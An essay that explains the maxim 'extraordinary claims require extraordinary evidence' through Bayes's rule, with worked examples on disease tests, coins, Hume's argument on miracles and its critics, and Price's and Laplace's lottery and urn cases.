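# Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence and Bayes's rule

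## The maxim and Bayes's rule

The maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that the less likely a claim seems beforehand, the better the evidence for it has to be. Scientists and sceptics cite it most often against reports of telepathy, alien visitors and miracles. Many of them consider it a loose wording of Bayes's rule, the theorem of probability theory that determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

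The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony loses force as the fact it reports becomes more unusual. His own rule for judging a witness to a miracle is known as Hume's maxim. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace held that the more extraordinary an event is, "the greater the need of its being supported by strong proofs" (Laplace, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, English translation, 1902). According to the chronology in O'Toole (2021), *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, the sociologist Marcello Truzzi asked for "extraordinary proof" in 1975, and the astronomer Carl Sagan, who made the saying famous, used the present wording in 1977.

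Sagan did not define "extraordinary". Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, blames this for much of the maxim's misuse, and *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* (2016) calls the phrase "dangerously poorly-defined". Probability theory offers one way to define the word.

### The rule in odds

H stands for a claim and E for a piece of evidence. A person's credence in H is their degree of belief in it, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The prior, P(H), is their credence before taking account of E, and the posterior, P(H | E), is their credence afterwards. The bar means "given".

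There are two ways to work out the probability that H and E are both true. One can multiply the probability of E by the probability of H given E, or multiply the probability of H by the probability of E given H. Both must give the same answer, so

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The awkward term is P(E), the overall probability of the evidence from all causes. It disappears if one writes the same equation for "not H" and divides the one by the other:

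P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes's rule, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose one person in a thousand has a certain disease, and a positive test is a hundred times as probable in someone who has it as in someone who does not. The prior odds of illness are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 100 gives odds of 100 to 999, a probability of 100/1,099, or about 9%. Equivalently, among 100,000 people, 100 are ill and 99,900 are well. If the test is positive for 90 of the ill and 0.9% of the well, about 899 people, then only 90 of the 989 people who test positive are ill. For a positive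 result to make illness more likely than not, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 999.

*A Bayesian Discrete Framework for Enhancing Decision-Making Processes in Clinical Trial Designs (2026)* has a similar example. A positive HIV test is 47.5 times as probable in an infected person as in an uninfected one, which counts as strong evidence on the usual scales. Yet the probability of infection after a positive test is still below 5%, because so few people in the general population carry the virus.

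In Bayesian terms, an extraordinary claim is one with a low prior probability, and evidence makes it more probable than not exactly when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds against it. To reach 95% probability, the ratio must be 19 times those odds, or about 19,000 for the disease. These thresholds are theorems, so nobody who accepts the probability calculus can dispute them. People do dispute which numbers to use and whether this is what the maxim means.

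### The same sum in bits

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A likelihood ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence, a ratio of 4 is two bits, and a ratio of 8 is three. Odds of 1 to 999 are about −9.96 bits, and a likelihood ratio of 100 adds 6.64, which gives −3.32 bits, or odds of about 1 to 10, the same 9% as before. Even odds are zero bits, so the claim needs about 9.96 bits of evidence to reach them.

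Suppose one coin in a thousand has two heads and the rest are fair, and a coin picked at random is tossed repeatedly. Each head is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so it adds one bit of evidence that the coin has two heads. After seven heads in a row, the probability that it does is 11%. After ten, the likelihood ratio is 1,024 and the probability is just over one half.

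Bits also show how far apart small probabilities can be. People may call both one in a hundred and one in a million "very unlikely", but the two are about 13.3 bits apart, according to Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online mathematics reference. Going from 11% to 10% takes only 0.15 bits. Calling a claim extraordinary without giving its probability therefore leaves the amount of evidence required almost entirely unspecified.

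### When a hypothesis covers many values

The probability of ten heads from the two-headed coin is 1. The vaguer hypothesis "this coin is biased" gives no definite probability, since the coin might land heads 60% of the time, or 95%. To get a single number, one must take a weighted average over the possible biases. A likelihood ratio calculated from such an average is called a Bayes factor. If every bias from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, the average probability of ten heads is 1/11, and the Bayes factor against a fair coin is 1,024/11, or about 93. If all the weight is on two-headedness, the same ten tosses give a Bayes factor of 1,024.

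The weights given to a hypothesis's possible values can decide whether the evidence against it looks strong. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), on testing causal explanations, gives an example in which the Bayes factor against a rival hypothesis is 20.67 when the rival's possible values carry equal weight and 2.73 under the least favourable weights. From even prior odds, the probability of the hypothesis favoured over the rival would be 95% in the first case and 73% in the second.

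The same work gives 20 as the conventional threshold for "strong" evidence, while *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* (2023), on the search for extraterrestrial life, gives 10. Both cite the same 1995 scale. Even a factor of 20 would raise the probability of the disease only from one in a thousand to 2%. *Deconstructing Alien Hunting* connects the threshold to Sagan's maxim, arguing that when the prior preference for a hypothesis is far above the threshold, overturning it takes evidence far stronger than the threshold. It considers such a preference reasonable when a large body of earlier data supports it.

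### Improbable if the claim is false

The numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, can't exceed 1. Raising it from 50% to 100% only doubles the ratio, a gain of one bit. A large ratio therefore needs a small denominator, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false. For the ratio to exceed 999, that probability must be less than one in 999. So evidence is strong when it would hardly ever turn up if the claim were false, and it need not be strange.

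Mark Xu, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses his own name as the example. He puts the prior odds that a given stranger is called Mark Xu at a generous one to a million. Once he has introduced himself, a listener would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence has that name on it. The introduction therefore has a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. Xu infers this from the bet, so his figure depends on his guess about what odds the listener would accept, but the order of magnitude is believable. People seldom give false names, and someone who did would have many to choose from.

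Low probability is not enough by itself, though. With a fair coin, any particular sequence of ten heads and tails is as improbable as ten heads, and most of those sequences are no evidence of anything. Laplace gives the example of letters lying on a table in the order "Constantinople". Chance would produce that order as often as any other. But because the word is in use, a person arranging the letters is far more likely to spell it than to produce any particular jumble, so we infer that somebody arranged them.

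### The event, the claim and the report

Arguments about the maxim often go wrong over what "claim" refers to. Suppose a friend says that she tossed a fair coin ten times and got ten heads. The run of heads is an event, which either happened or did not. The claim is the proposition that it happened, and we assign a credence to that proposition. Her report is the evidence. The rarity of the run, one in 1,024, goes into the prior odds. Her honesty and memory go into the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that she would tell this story if the run happened, divided by the probability that she would tell it if the run did not happen. A web essay also titled *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence* interprets Sagan's "claim" as the proposition, and holds that testimony has to be split into a proposition and some evidence for it.

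Truzzi's *On the Extraordinary* rates events from ordinary to extraordinary, witnesses from credible to non-credible, and narratives from plausible to implausible, each on a separate scale. He separated them because he thought critics of parapsychology were using the strangeness of an event to conclude that the experimenter had committed fraud. The odds form supports him only in part. A strange story does not make the friend less honest in general, and it leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. But the less probable the reported event, the more probable it is that this particular report is false, as Laplace had already observed of witnesses who deceive or are deceived.

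Truzzi also separated events from their explanations. The coin may have landed heads ten times without being two-headed, if the friend has learned to control the toss. The ratio of 1,024 compared a two-headed coin only with a fair toss, so a serious possibility of trickery would lower it. Truzzi added that even if somebody did score above chance at guessing, and every ordinary explanation failed, telepathy would still have to be weighed against other extraordinary explanations.

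### Deming's reading: a great mass of ordinary evidence

Deming, of the University of Oklahoma, does not accept the translation of the maxim into probabilities. Drawing on Hume, he concludes that "extraordinary" means numerous. On his account, a claim is extraordinary when a massive body of observations directly contradicts it, and extraordinary evidence is a very large number of ordinary observations supporting the claim. If people have seen a released piece of lead fall a million times, it would take a million and one observations of lead staying suspended in air to establish that it does.

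This count gives every observation the same weight, which is hard to defend. *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events* cites the standard result that after n contrary cases the probability of the uncommon one falls as 1/(n + 2) and never reaches zero. With n at a million, the prior odds against are about a million to one, or 20 bits. Four independent observations, each a hundred times as probable if the lead floats as if it sinks, would outweigh that and leave odds of about a hundred to one in favour. This calculation requires the observations to be independent, and one concealed magnet could account for all four. A hundred thousand sightings of the same magnet would be no better, and Deming's tally also ignores whether observations are independent.

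He is more convincing about which claims count as extraordinary. The contrary observations must be of the same kind of thing, so a million falling stones do not make an aeroplane's flight extraordinary, since stones have no engines or wings. In Bayesian terms, he is asking for the right reference class, the set of past cases from which one takes a starting probability. But he goes too far on cold fusion, where he holds that if even one parameter of the apparatus has changed, earlier failures no longer count and a single success stands at "one-to-zero". Nearly every experiment differs from earlier ones in some parameter, and failures in similar apparatus are surely still evidence.

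Some people who would not accept Deming's arithmetic share his worry that the maxim is misused. His example is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. Two critics called it an extraordinary claim although, in his view, the sediments held substantial evidence for it. McMahon, in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, finds the maxim justified against claims known to be highly improbable or contrary to well-substantiated science, but irrational against some other claims people use it on. The Bayesian restatement also limits the maxim. So8res (2016) spells out this corollary in *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, and warns that people tend to ask for extraordinary evidence when an ordinary claim is unwelcome.

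### What the sum leaves open

In the disease example, the prior was a frequency that anyone can look up. Most disputed claims have no such frequency, and how surprising a claim seems is a poor substitute. Truzzi noticed that scientists found Bigfoot more bizarre than telepathy, although a new species of ape would disturb zoology much less than telepathy would disturb psychology. Even an accurate frequency may give the wrong prior if it leaves out other relevant knowledge. Laplace calculated from five thousand years of sunrises that the odds were 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that they were incomparably greater for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

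Rival explanations limit the likelihood ratio of any piece of evidence. These are ways the evidence could have arisen if the claim were false, such as error, fraud or chance. Suppose a laboratory mixes up one sample in 200, and half the mix-ups produce a false positive. A positive result then has a probability of at least one in 400 when the claim is false, so the ratio cannot exceed 400, however precise the instrument. If the prior odds of having the disease are 1 to 400 or lower, a single positive result cannot raise its probability above 50%.

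People can have different priors for the same claim. Secular Frontier's *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence (ECREE), Part 1*, a blog post defending the Bayesian reading, grants that a claim can be extraordinary for one person and not for another. For example, a healing attributed to the Virgin Mary is very extraordinary to a naturalist and perhaps not at all so to a Catholic. If two people have prior odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, and both assign the evidence a likelihood ratio of 100, their posterior probabilities are about 9% and 92%. The evidence raises both people's log odds by 6.64 bits, so the gap between them in bits does not change.

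## Hume's single witness to a miracle

"Of Miracles" is the tenth section of Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, first published in 1748. In it, Hume considers how far we should believe people who report miracles. Defenders of Christianity at the time cited miracles as evidence for their doctrines, and Hume hoped his argument would be "an everlasting check to all kinds of superstitious delusion".

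Hume defines a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". In a footnote he adds that a deity or some other invisible agent must cause the violation. His argument does not depend on this addition, because someone who cannot establish that a dead man came back to life cannot establish that God raised him either.

### The argument of the essay

Hume starts from the principle that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Our evidence about things we have not observed comes from experience, and we trust witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. How much we should trust them depends on their number, their character, the way they tell their story, and what they report. Their word counts for less when the event is more unusual.

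Hume calls the evidence of uniform experience a "proof" and that of mixed experience a "probability". The laws of nature rest on uniform experience, so there is a proof against any miracle. If the testimony for a miracle is so good that it would be a proof by itself, Hume says there is "proof against proof", and the stronger prevails, though the weaker reduces its force.

Hume's maxim is that testimony can establish a miracle only if it is "of such a kind, that its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event it reports. Even when testimony meets this condition, he adds, we may keep only as much confidence as remains after "deducting the inferior" argument. If somebody tells him that a dead man was restored to life, he compares the chance that the witness is lying or mistaken with the chance that the event happened. He says he will "always reject the greater miracle".

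In the second part of the essay, Hume says he has been far too generous in supposing that testimony for a miracle could be so good. He claims that no miracle in history has had enough witnesses of unquestioned good sense, education and integrity. He adds that people enjoy surprise and wonder, that believers may lie for a holy cause, and that most miracle stories come from "ignorant and barbarous nations".

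### Hume's maxim in symbols

Let M stand for "the miracle happened" and T for "the witness reports it". By Bayes's rule, the report makes the miracle more probable than not exactly when

P(M) × P(T | M) > P(not M) × P(T | not M).

Hume used no symbols, and it is not obvious which probabilities he meant to compare. The philosopher of science John Earman goes through several candidates. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), argues that since the witness has already spoken, both sides of the comparison should take her report into account:

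P(M | T) > P(not M | T).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so this inequality holds exactly when P(M | T) is above one half. Given any evidence, any claim is more probable than not when it is more probable than its negation, so on this reading Hume's maxim is a tautology.

Donald Gillies and Jordan Howard Sobel instead compared the miracle with a false report of it, using probabilities from before anyone has testified:

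P(M) > P(not M and T).

Any testimony T that makes a miracle M probable must meet the condition P(M) > P(not M and T), because P(M) is at least as large as P(M and T), which must itself exceed P(not M and T). But testimony can meet this condition and still leave the miracle improbable, because P(M) includes cases in which the miracle happened and the witness did not report it. Sobel later included the testimony on both sides, as P(M and T) > P(not M and T). Dividing by P(T) gives Earman's tautology, P(M | T) > P(not M | T). Millican (1993) objected that Sobel had ignored the words "of such a kind", which suggest that Hume was thinking about types of testimony.

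Richard Price, the minister who published Bayes's essay after its author's death, seems to have taken Hume to mean

P(M) > P(not M | T).

We can reasonably believe a report even if the event was less probable before the report than the report is likely to be false afterwards. Price imagined a witness who is right ten times for every time he is wrong. If his reports of some one-in-a-million event are right that often, the event has a probability of 10/11 once he reports it. We should then believe him, even though one in a million is far less than the 1/11 probability that he is wrong. Price thought he had refuted Hume, but requiring the event's prior probability to be the higher of the two would count its rarity twice, because the probability that the report is false already takes that rarity into account.

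Peter Millican, a Hume scholar, offers a reading in terms of types. In Millican's *Earman on Hume on Miracles* (2013), each kind of testimony has a typical rate of falsehood, f, whatever it happens to report. Let m be the prior of the miracle. The probability of a true report of it is m(1 − f), and the probability of a false one is (1 − m)f. The true report is the more probable when

m − mf > f − mf,

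that is, when f < m. This corresponds closely to Hume's wording, and it is no tautology. One can know both numbers before the witness speaks, and together they determine whether to believe her.

### One witness and her false reports

Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in a million, which is generous for a resurrection but keeps the arithmetic simple. If the miracle happens, the witness has a 90% chance of reporting it. Over 100 million occasions, we would expect the miracle to happen 100 times and the witness to report it 90 times. The number of false reports she makes on the other 99,999,900 occasions depends on how often she reports the miracle when it has not happened.

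| Rate of false reports | True reports | False reports | Probability of the miracle, given a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 10 million | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 90 | 1 | 99% |

After her report, the miracle is more probable than not only if her rate of false reports is below 9 in 10 million. At 9.5 in 10 million, there are 95 false reports to 90 true ones, so the miracle is slightly less probable than not. Gillies and Sobel's condition is still satisfied, because the miracle happens 100 times and is falsely reported only 95 times. How reliably she would report a real miracle matters much less. If she never missed one, the probability in the top row would rise only from 0.09% to 0.1%.

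The rate in the table is the chance that the witness would report a resurrection when there had been none. It is lower than her general error rate, because few of her errors would be false reports of a resurrection. If she were wrong about one thing in a thousand, and one in 10,000 of her errors were such a report, the rate would be 1 in 10 million and we should probably believe her. If she longed for a miracle, or stood to gain from one, perhaps one in a hundred of her errors would be such a report. The rate would then be 1 in 100,000, and we should not believe her.

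Hume's remarks on credulity and pious fraud are therefore about the number that decides the case. Earman works out the same dependence for a sincere witness who may be deceived. He grants that Hume is entitled to think deception too common for any religious miracle to be credible, but adds that other people may estimate its frequency differently. Past cases could help settle the matter if people could agree on the reference class. Religious enthusiasts in general may often have believed in miracles that did not happen, but witnesses who think faith should not rest on miracles, and who take care to keep false ones out of the record, may have done so much less often.

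### Is Hume's maxim a truism?

Earman mainly objects that Hume's maxim has no content. He quotes George Campbell, a critic in Hume's day, who called it "a most certain truth" but the least significant that anyone had ever announced so solemnly. Earman makes the same objection to the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which admirers of Hume like to draw from the essay. Peter Annet, an earlier opponent of miracles, wrote that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof". Hume's Christian opponents agreed, but they thought they had such proof for some miracles, and the maxim could not settle whether they did.

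Millican replies that Earman has misread the comparison. Hume weighs the testimony "considered apart and in itself" against the event, and only the result determines how far to believe the report. Both sides of Earman's inequality already include that result. Millican's example is Fred, who takes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is wrong one time in a thousand, whether or not the person has the condition. Fred tests positive, but the probability that he has the condition is only 1 in 1,002.

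Hume's maxim would have helped Fred. An error by a test of this kind is far less "miraculous" than the condition, so he should not believe the result. Millican credits Hume with anticipating by more than two centuries what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy, the habit of ignoring how rare something is when judging evidence for it. Fred's case seems a fair answer to the charge that the maxim is trivial, because if he knew only to believe whatever was more probable than not, he would still have to work out what that was.

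Stephen Nygaard rejects both readings in *The Failure of Mathematical Formulations of Hume's Maxim* (Secular Web, 2021), calling Earman's formula valid but useless and Millican's invalid. His counterexample to Millican is a test for a virus that infects 2% of the population. The test detects 90% of infections and gives the right answer for 99% of uninfected people, so about 35% of positive results are wrong. Nygaard takes this 35% as f and the 2% infection rate as m. Because f is larger than m, under Millican's rule we should not believe a positive result, although it is almost twice as likely to be right as wrong.

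But 35% is the probability that a result is wrong once we know it is positive, and Millican's f is the error rate of the test as a whole. Among 10,000 people the test misses 20 infections and gives 98 false alarms, which makes 118 errors, or 1.18%. That is less than 2%, so Millican's rule gives the right verdict. Nygaard mentions this figure in a note and sees no use in comparing it with m. In fact the comparison always works for a yes-or-no question, even when the two kinds of error are not equally common. The overall error rate is

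P(M) × P(not T | M) + P(not M) × P(T | not M).

Let M be the event that the miracle happened and T the event that the witness reports it. The witness can be wrong by missing a miracle that happened or by reporting one that didn't, so the total probability of error is P(M) × P(not T | M) + P(not M) × P(T | not M). Subtracting this from P(M) leaves P(M) × P(T | M) − P(not M) × P(T | not M), which is positive exactly when a report of M is more likely true than false.

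The rule fails when f covers more than the question at hand, and Millican concedes this. His example is a radio report that a 100-to-1 outsider has won a horse race after a pile-up. The announcer is more likely to make some mistake than that horse is to win in that way, and yet we rightly believe him, as we believe the newspaper's lottery number in Price's well-known objection to Hume. A mistaken announcer could have named many other horses. Millican therefore revises Hume's maxim. Testimony of a given kind can establish a miracle only if a report of it, supposing it did not happen, would be even less probable than the miracle itself:

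P(T | not M) < P(M).

Earman had also considered this inequality as a possible meaning of Price's paraphrase. He noted that it is nearly a necessary condition when M is a miracle. The exact condition uses the prior odds of M instead of P(M), and the two are almost equal for something as rare as a miracle. Earman and Millican therefore disagree little about the mathematics, and mainly about whether Hume deserves credit for the result.

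Nygaard makes a stronger point when he doubts that anyone can assign a reasonably precise probability to the truth of human testimony, except when the story is so implausible that nobody needs a formula. Suppose Sophia says she has just seen your mother at the supermarket. Without calculating anything, you would normally believe her, hesitate if your mother lived a thousand miles away, and be sure Sophia was mistaken if your mother had died ten years ago. Secular Web proposes that we ask whether the witnesses are more compelling than the science behind the laws they contradict. This is easier to apply than a formula, but Fred went wrong about his test by relying on the same sort of word as "compelling".

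### From uniform experience to a "proof"

Earman's second charge is about Hume's "proof" against miracles. He attributes to Hume a simple rule of induction: if enough cases of a certain kind have all turned out the same way, the probability that every such case does is 1. A miracle is an exception to a law that uniform experience supports, so under this rule its probability is "flatly zero". Bayes's rule then multiplies zero by the likelihood ratio, so no testimony, however good, can raise the probability.

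If that were a sound way to reason, a good deal of science would be pointless. Physicists have observed enormous numbers of protons and have never seen one decay. Earman points out that they still spend money on experiments to detect proton decay, which would make no sense if they were certain it never happens. Under Bayes and Price's more cautious rule, even a million uniform results leave some doubt about the next one.

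Earman supports the point with one of Hume's own examples, an Indian prince who refused to believe in ice. Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony. But the prince had always seen water stay liquid, so under the rule Earman describes, he should have rejected ice whatever anybody told him. Hume answered in a later note that the prince had no experience of water in a cold climate, so ice was not contrary to uniform experience in the same circumstances. Earman thinks this doesn't help, because nobody knows beforehand which circumstances matter. If our species arose in the heat of Africa, all of humanity was once in the prince's position. He suggests that a sensible prince would remember that steam condenses and molten metal hardens as they cool, and would give ice a small probability that testimony could raise.

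Hume's defenders reply that by "proof" he never meant probability 1. Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, points out that Hume thought no matter of fact was certain and allowed that the sun might not rise tomorrow. A "proof" leaves no grounds for doubt, but it does not make the contrary impossible. Millican cites a letter of 1761 in which Hume says that proofs have degrees, and that "when a weaker proof is opposed to a stronger, it is overcome". A proof that another can overcome cannot amount to certainty, so on this point the text supports Hume's defenders.

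Millican complains that Earman left that sentence out when he set out the charge, but Earman quoted it a few pages later and drew a consequence from it. If the probability of a miracle is merely tiny, a miracle differs only in degree from a marvel, Hume's word for an event that is astonishing but breaks no law. Hume allows that good testimony can establish marvels, so it is hard to see why still better testimony could not establish a miracle. Millican accepts this and says Hume never tried to rule it out.

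### Probability without numbers

Vanderburgh argues mainly that all the translations are mistaken, because Hume's probability is not mathematical. Following Dorothy Coleman and L. Jonathan Cohen, he distinguishes the mathematical scale, on which the lowest value means that a claim is impossible, from the scale he attributes to Hume, on which it means only that there is no proof of the claim. This way of grading evidence comes from the law. Medieval jurists normally required two witnesses for a full proof and treated one witness as half a proof. English courts still do not put a number on "reasonable doubt". Hume had read Price, who did use the mathematics, but did not revise his account to answer him, and Vanderburgh infers from this that Hume left numbers out on purpose.

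This would also explain the last part of Hume's maxim, about "deducting the inferior". Earman calls it nonsense, since the weighing is already done once we know that the miracle is more probable than not, and deducting again counts the same evidence twice. Subtraction does go wrong with ordinary probabilities. The chance of not throwing a six is 5/6 and the chance of throwing one is 1/6. Subtracting gives a 4/6 chance of not throwing a six, and so a 2/6 chance of throwing one, which is double the true figure. Vanderburgh answers that dice are the wrong comparison. A jury that hears one very reliable witness contradicted by three less reliable ones will reach a verdict with little confidence, because the testimonies partly cancel.

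Hume's subtraction also works with ordinary probability, though, if both sides are measured in bits. With a rate of false reports of 1 in 10 million, the testimony of the witness in the table has a likelihood ratio of 9 million, or about 23.1 bits. The prior odds against the miracle are about 19.9 bits. Her testimony is stronger, and subtracting the prior odds leaves 3.2 bits, or odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the miracle. This counts nothing twice as long as the two sides are measured separately, as they are on Millican's reading.

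Hume's comparison still works if Vanderburgh is right, because even on a scale without numbers one can ask whether a false report of this kind would be more surprising than the event. Vanderburgh also thinks that Hume would have wanted a probability of more than 51% before believing anything, but that only raises the threshold. He leaves open whether mathematical or non-mathematical probability is the right kind for evidence about miracles, and says that those who use the mathematics have not yet proved their case.

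### Whether any testimony could be enough

Hume gives an example of testimony that would be enough. If authors in all languages agreed that the whole earth was dark for eight days from the first of January 1600, and travellers everywhere found the same tradition, philosophers ought to accept it as certain. But if all her physicians and the whole court said that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her grave and then returned to rule for three more years, he would not have the least inclination to believe it and would suppose that her death had been faked. In the first editions he wrote that no testimony for any miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability". In 1768 he changed "can ever possibly amount" to "has ever amounted", but he still held that testimony could never prove a miracle well enough to found a religion on it.

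Earman distinguishes two claims. The first is that for any particular witness who sometimes errs or lies, some story is so improbable that we should not believe it from her. This is correct, and it is what the Romans meant when they said they would not believe such a story even from Cato. It does not follow that some story is so improbable that we should not believe it from any possible witness, because as long as the prior is above zero, some rate of false reports is low enough. In the table, one false report in 10 million was low enough for a prior of one in a million. For a prior of one in a trillion, the rate would have to be about a million times lower. No single human being may be that reliable, although several independent witnesses together might be.

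Whether any actual witness has reached that threshold is an empirical question, and Earman does not expect the answer to favor believers. He gives little credence to reports of miracles or alien abductions, and suspects that the atmosphere of a faith-healing meeting makes accurate reporting nearly impossible. He presents this as a personal opinion that only research into collective hysteria and particular cases could confirm.

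## A lottery number in the newspaper

Price's objection to Hume starts from newspaper reports that people believe at once. He made it in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767), which *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) calls a direct probabilistic challenge to "Of Miracles". In *Richard Price, the First Bayesian* (2018), Stigler argues that Price already had this aim in 1763, when he was working on Bayes's essay, but kept it to himself.

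Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and carries nine uncommon stories, for example that somebody has reached his hundredth year, that lightning has killed a man, or that a woman has given birth to triplets. Each event is rarer than a mistake in that newspaper. But anyone who rejected all nine stories for this reason would be treating a paper that is right six times in nine as if it were never right. Price adds that any particular lottery result is almost inconceivably improbable, yet the most ordinary report convinces us that it happened.

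This is a fair objection to anyone who only compares the rarity of an event with how often the witness is wrong, which is how Price understood Hume's maxim. It doesn't explain how a source that is wrong once in a thousand times can establish something with a prior probability of one in many millions.

### The printed result

A lottery that draws six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results, all equally probable. Suppose a newspaper misprints one result in 1,000, and a misprint is equally likely to produce any of the wrong results. This morning it prints 5, 11, 23, 28, 37 and 44.

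The prior odds of that result are 1 to 13,983,815. If those numbers came up, the probability that the paper would print them is 99.9%. If any other result came up, the paper must have made a misprint, which has a probability of one in 1,000, and the misprint must have produced these six numbers out of 13,983,815 possible wrong results. The probability of both is about one in 14 billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 14 billion, and the posterior odds are 999 to 1, a probability of 99.9%.

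The size of the lottery makes no difference to this answer. With N possible results and an error rate of e, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − e) / [e / (N − 1)] = (1 − e)(N − 1) / e.

Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the prior odds, 1/(N − 1), gives posterior odds of (1 − e)/e, which don't depend on N. A larger lottery makes each result less probable beforehand, but it makes a misprint that produces that particular result less probable to the same degree. We can believe the printed numbers exactly as much as we trust the paper to print lottery numbers correctly. Price wrote that testimony can "communicate its own probability" to an event.

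### The ticket-holder

Suppose a man with one ticket in the same lottery says he has won the jackpot. The prior probability is again 1 in 13,983,816. Assume that every winner would say so and that one loser in 1,000 would falsely claim to have won. The likelihood ratio is then only 1,000, and the posterior odds are 1,000 to 13,983,815, or about 1 to 14,000. If 13,983,816 people held different tickets, we would expect one winner and nearly 14,000 liars.

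| | Printed result | Ticket-holder's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 13,983,816 | 1 in 13,983,816 |
| How often the source goes wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Probability of this report if it is false | about 1 in 14 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 14 billion | 1,000 |
| Posterior | 99.9% | about 0.007% |

A newspaper that misprints the winning number could print any of millions of others, so it would rarely print this particular one by mistake. But losers who lie all make the same claim, that their own ticket won. The man's word alone makes his win more probable than not only if fewer than one loser in 14 million would lie.

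Price recognized that some reports deserve more suspicion than others. He says we would immediately believe that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but would hesitate if we heard that it was number 1, although the two are equally probable. If a man told us that he had passed the Guildhall during a draw and heard his age, the day of the month and the year drawn together, we would scarcely believe him. If he told us only the numbers, and we noticed the coincidence ourselves, we would have no special reason to doubt him. Price also imagines a company that has bet on a certain number. If someone who knew of the bet reported that this number had come up first, we would doubt him. We would believe a stranger who knew nothing of the bet, because he probably had no reason to name that number except that it was drawn.

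Suppose a newspaper's page template has 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in the space for the lottery result, and one misprint in 1,000 happens because someone forgot to replace those numbers. When the paper prints them, the probability that the lottery drew them is only about 7%. The lottery is as likely to draw them as any other combination, but this particular mistake always prints them.

### Laplace's two urns

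Laplace worked out both kinds of case with an urn. In one, the urn holds 1,000 numbers, and a witness who deceives one time in ten announces that number 79 came out. If he has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that he is right is 9/10. In the other, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the same witness announces the white ball. The prior is again one in 1,000, but the probability that he is right is now 9/1,008, less than 1%. The results differ because a lying witness could name any of 999 false numbers in the first case, but can only say "white" when a black ball is drawn in the second. With a million balls, one of them white, the probability would fall to 9 in 1,000,008.

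Laplace also considers a witness who has bet on number 79. If the bet leads him to name 79 in one of every nine lies, the probability that 79 was drawn drops from 90% to 7.5%, although the draw is the same.

Price had overlooked this in an example of his own. Someone takes a ball in the dark from a heap of 67 white and 33 black, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that it was black. Price gives odds of nine to one that the report is true, whether the heap of 100 has 33 black balls, ten or one. By Laplace's method the probabilities are 82%, 50% and 8%. Earman concludes that Price was wrong to think that improbability never weakens the report of an honest witness. Price would be right if "nine times in ten" meant that nine in ten of the witness's reports of black balls were true. But with only one black ball in the heap, the witness could keep up that record only by mistaking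 about one white ball in 990 for a black one.

Even a poor witness is useful when a false report could take many forms. Price imagines testimony that is false as often as it is true, reporting that a particular side of a die came up twice in two throws. The prior is 1 in 36. If the false reports are spread evenly over the other 35 pairs, the probability after the report is one half, as Price says. But if the witness were only asked whether that pair had come up, and he gave the wrong answer half the time, the probability would stay at 1 in 36. Laplace notes that when an urn holds only three numbers, a witness who tells the truth more than one time in three makes the number he announces more probable.

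Earman thinks a report of a miracle could resemble either of Laplace's urns. If a witness says that a man walked across a lake, and the only alternative is an empty lake, she can be wrong in only one way, as with the black balls. If she might have seen various other things, her errors could be spread over several different reports. His example of such an alternative, a man hanging by invisible wires from a balloon, seems badly chosen, because it would lead her to make the same false report. He concludes that the right comparison depends on the details of the case. But where a religion already honours a particular miracle, I expect false reports to be concentrated on it, much as they are concentrated on the number that a witness has bet on.

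### Craig, Lowder and Carrier

The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig (2018), in *Do Extraordinary Events Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, uses a lottery to argue against the maxim. He had heard on the news that a particular person in South Carolina had won a jackpot of over a billion dollars, at odds of about one in 320 million, and he believed it without needing extraordinary evidence. He says the maxim is false if "extraordinary evidence" means enormous or unusual evidence, and trivially true if it means only evidence that is more probable when the claim is true.

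Craig is right that the evidence does not have to be bulky or strange, but his condition that it need only be "more probable given the truth of the hypothesis than its falsehood" is far too weak. Evidence twice as probable if the person had won as if they had not would leave the probability of the win at about one in 160 million. To make the win more probable than not, the evidence has to be over 320 million times as probable if the person won as if they did not. Earlier in the same reply Craig writes "much more probable", which agrees with Bayes's rule if "much" can mean a factor of hundreds of millions.

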